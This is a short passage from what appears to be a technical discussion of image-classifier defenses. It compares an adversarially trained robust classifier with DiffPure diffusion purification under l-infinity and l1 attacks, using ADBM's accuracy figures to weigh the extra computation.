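The strongest argument for accepting the extra computation is protection against more kinds of attack. By ADBM's figures, the robust classifier is more accurate than DiffPure on a fixed mixture of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks only if more than about 56% of them are $\ell_\infty$. An attacker who can choose the bound will choose the one each defense handles worst, which leaves the robust classifier with 8.48% accuracy and DiffPure with 42.2%. A combination could therefore be worth the computation even with less than 70% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, provided it kept most of DiffPure's accuracy under the other two bounds. The operator would also have to compare it with a classifier trained on several kinds of attack, which might provide some of the same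 protection without running a diffusion model on every image.
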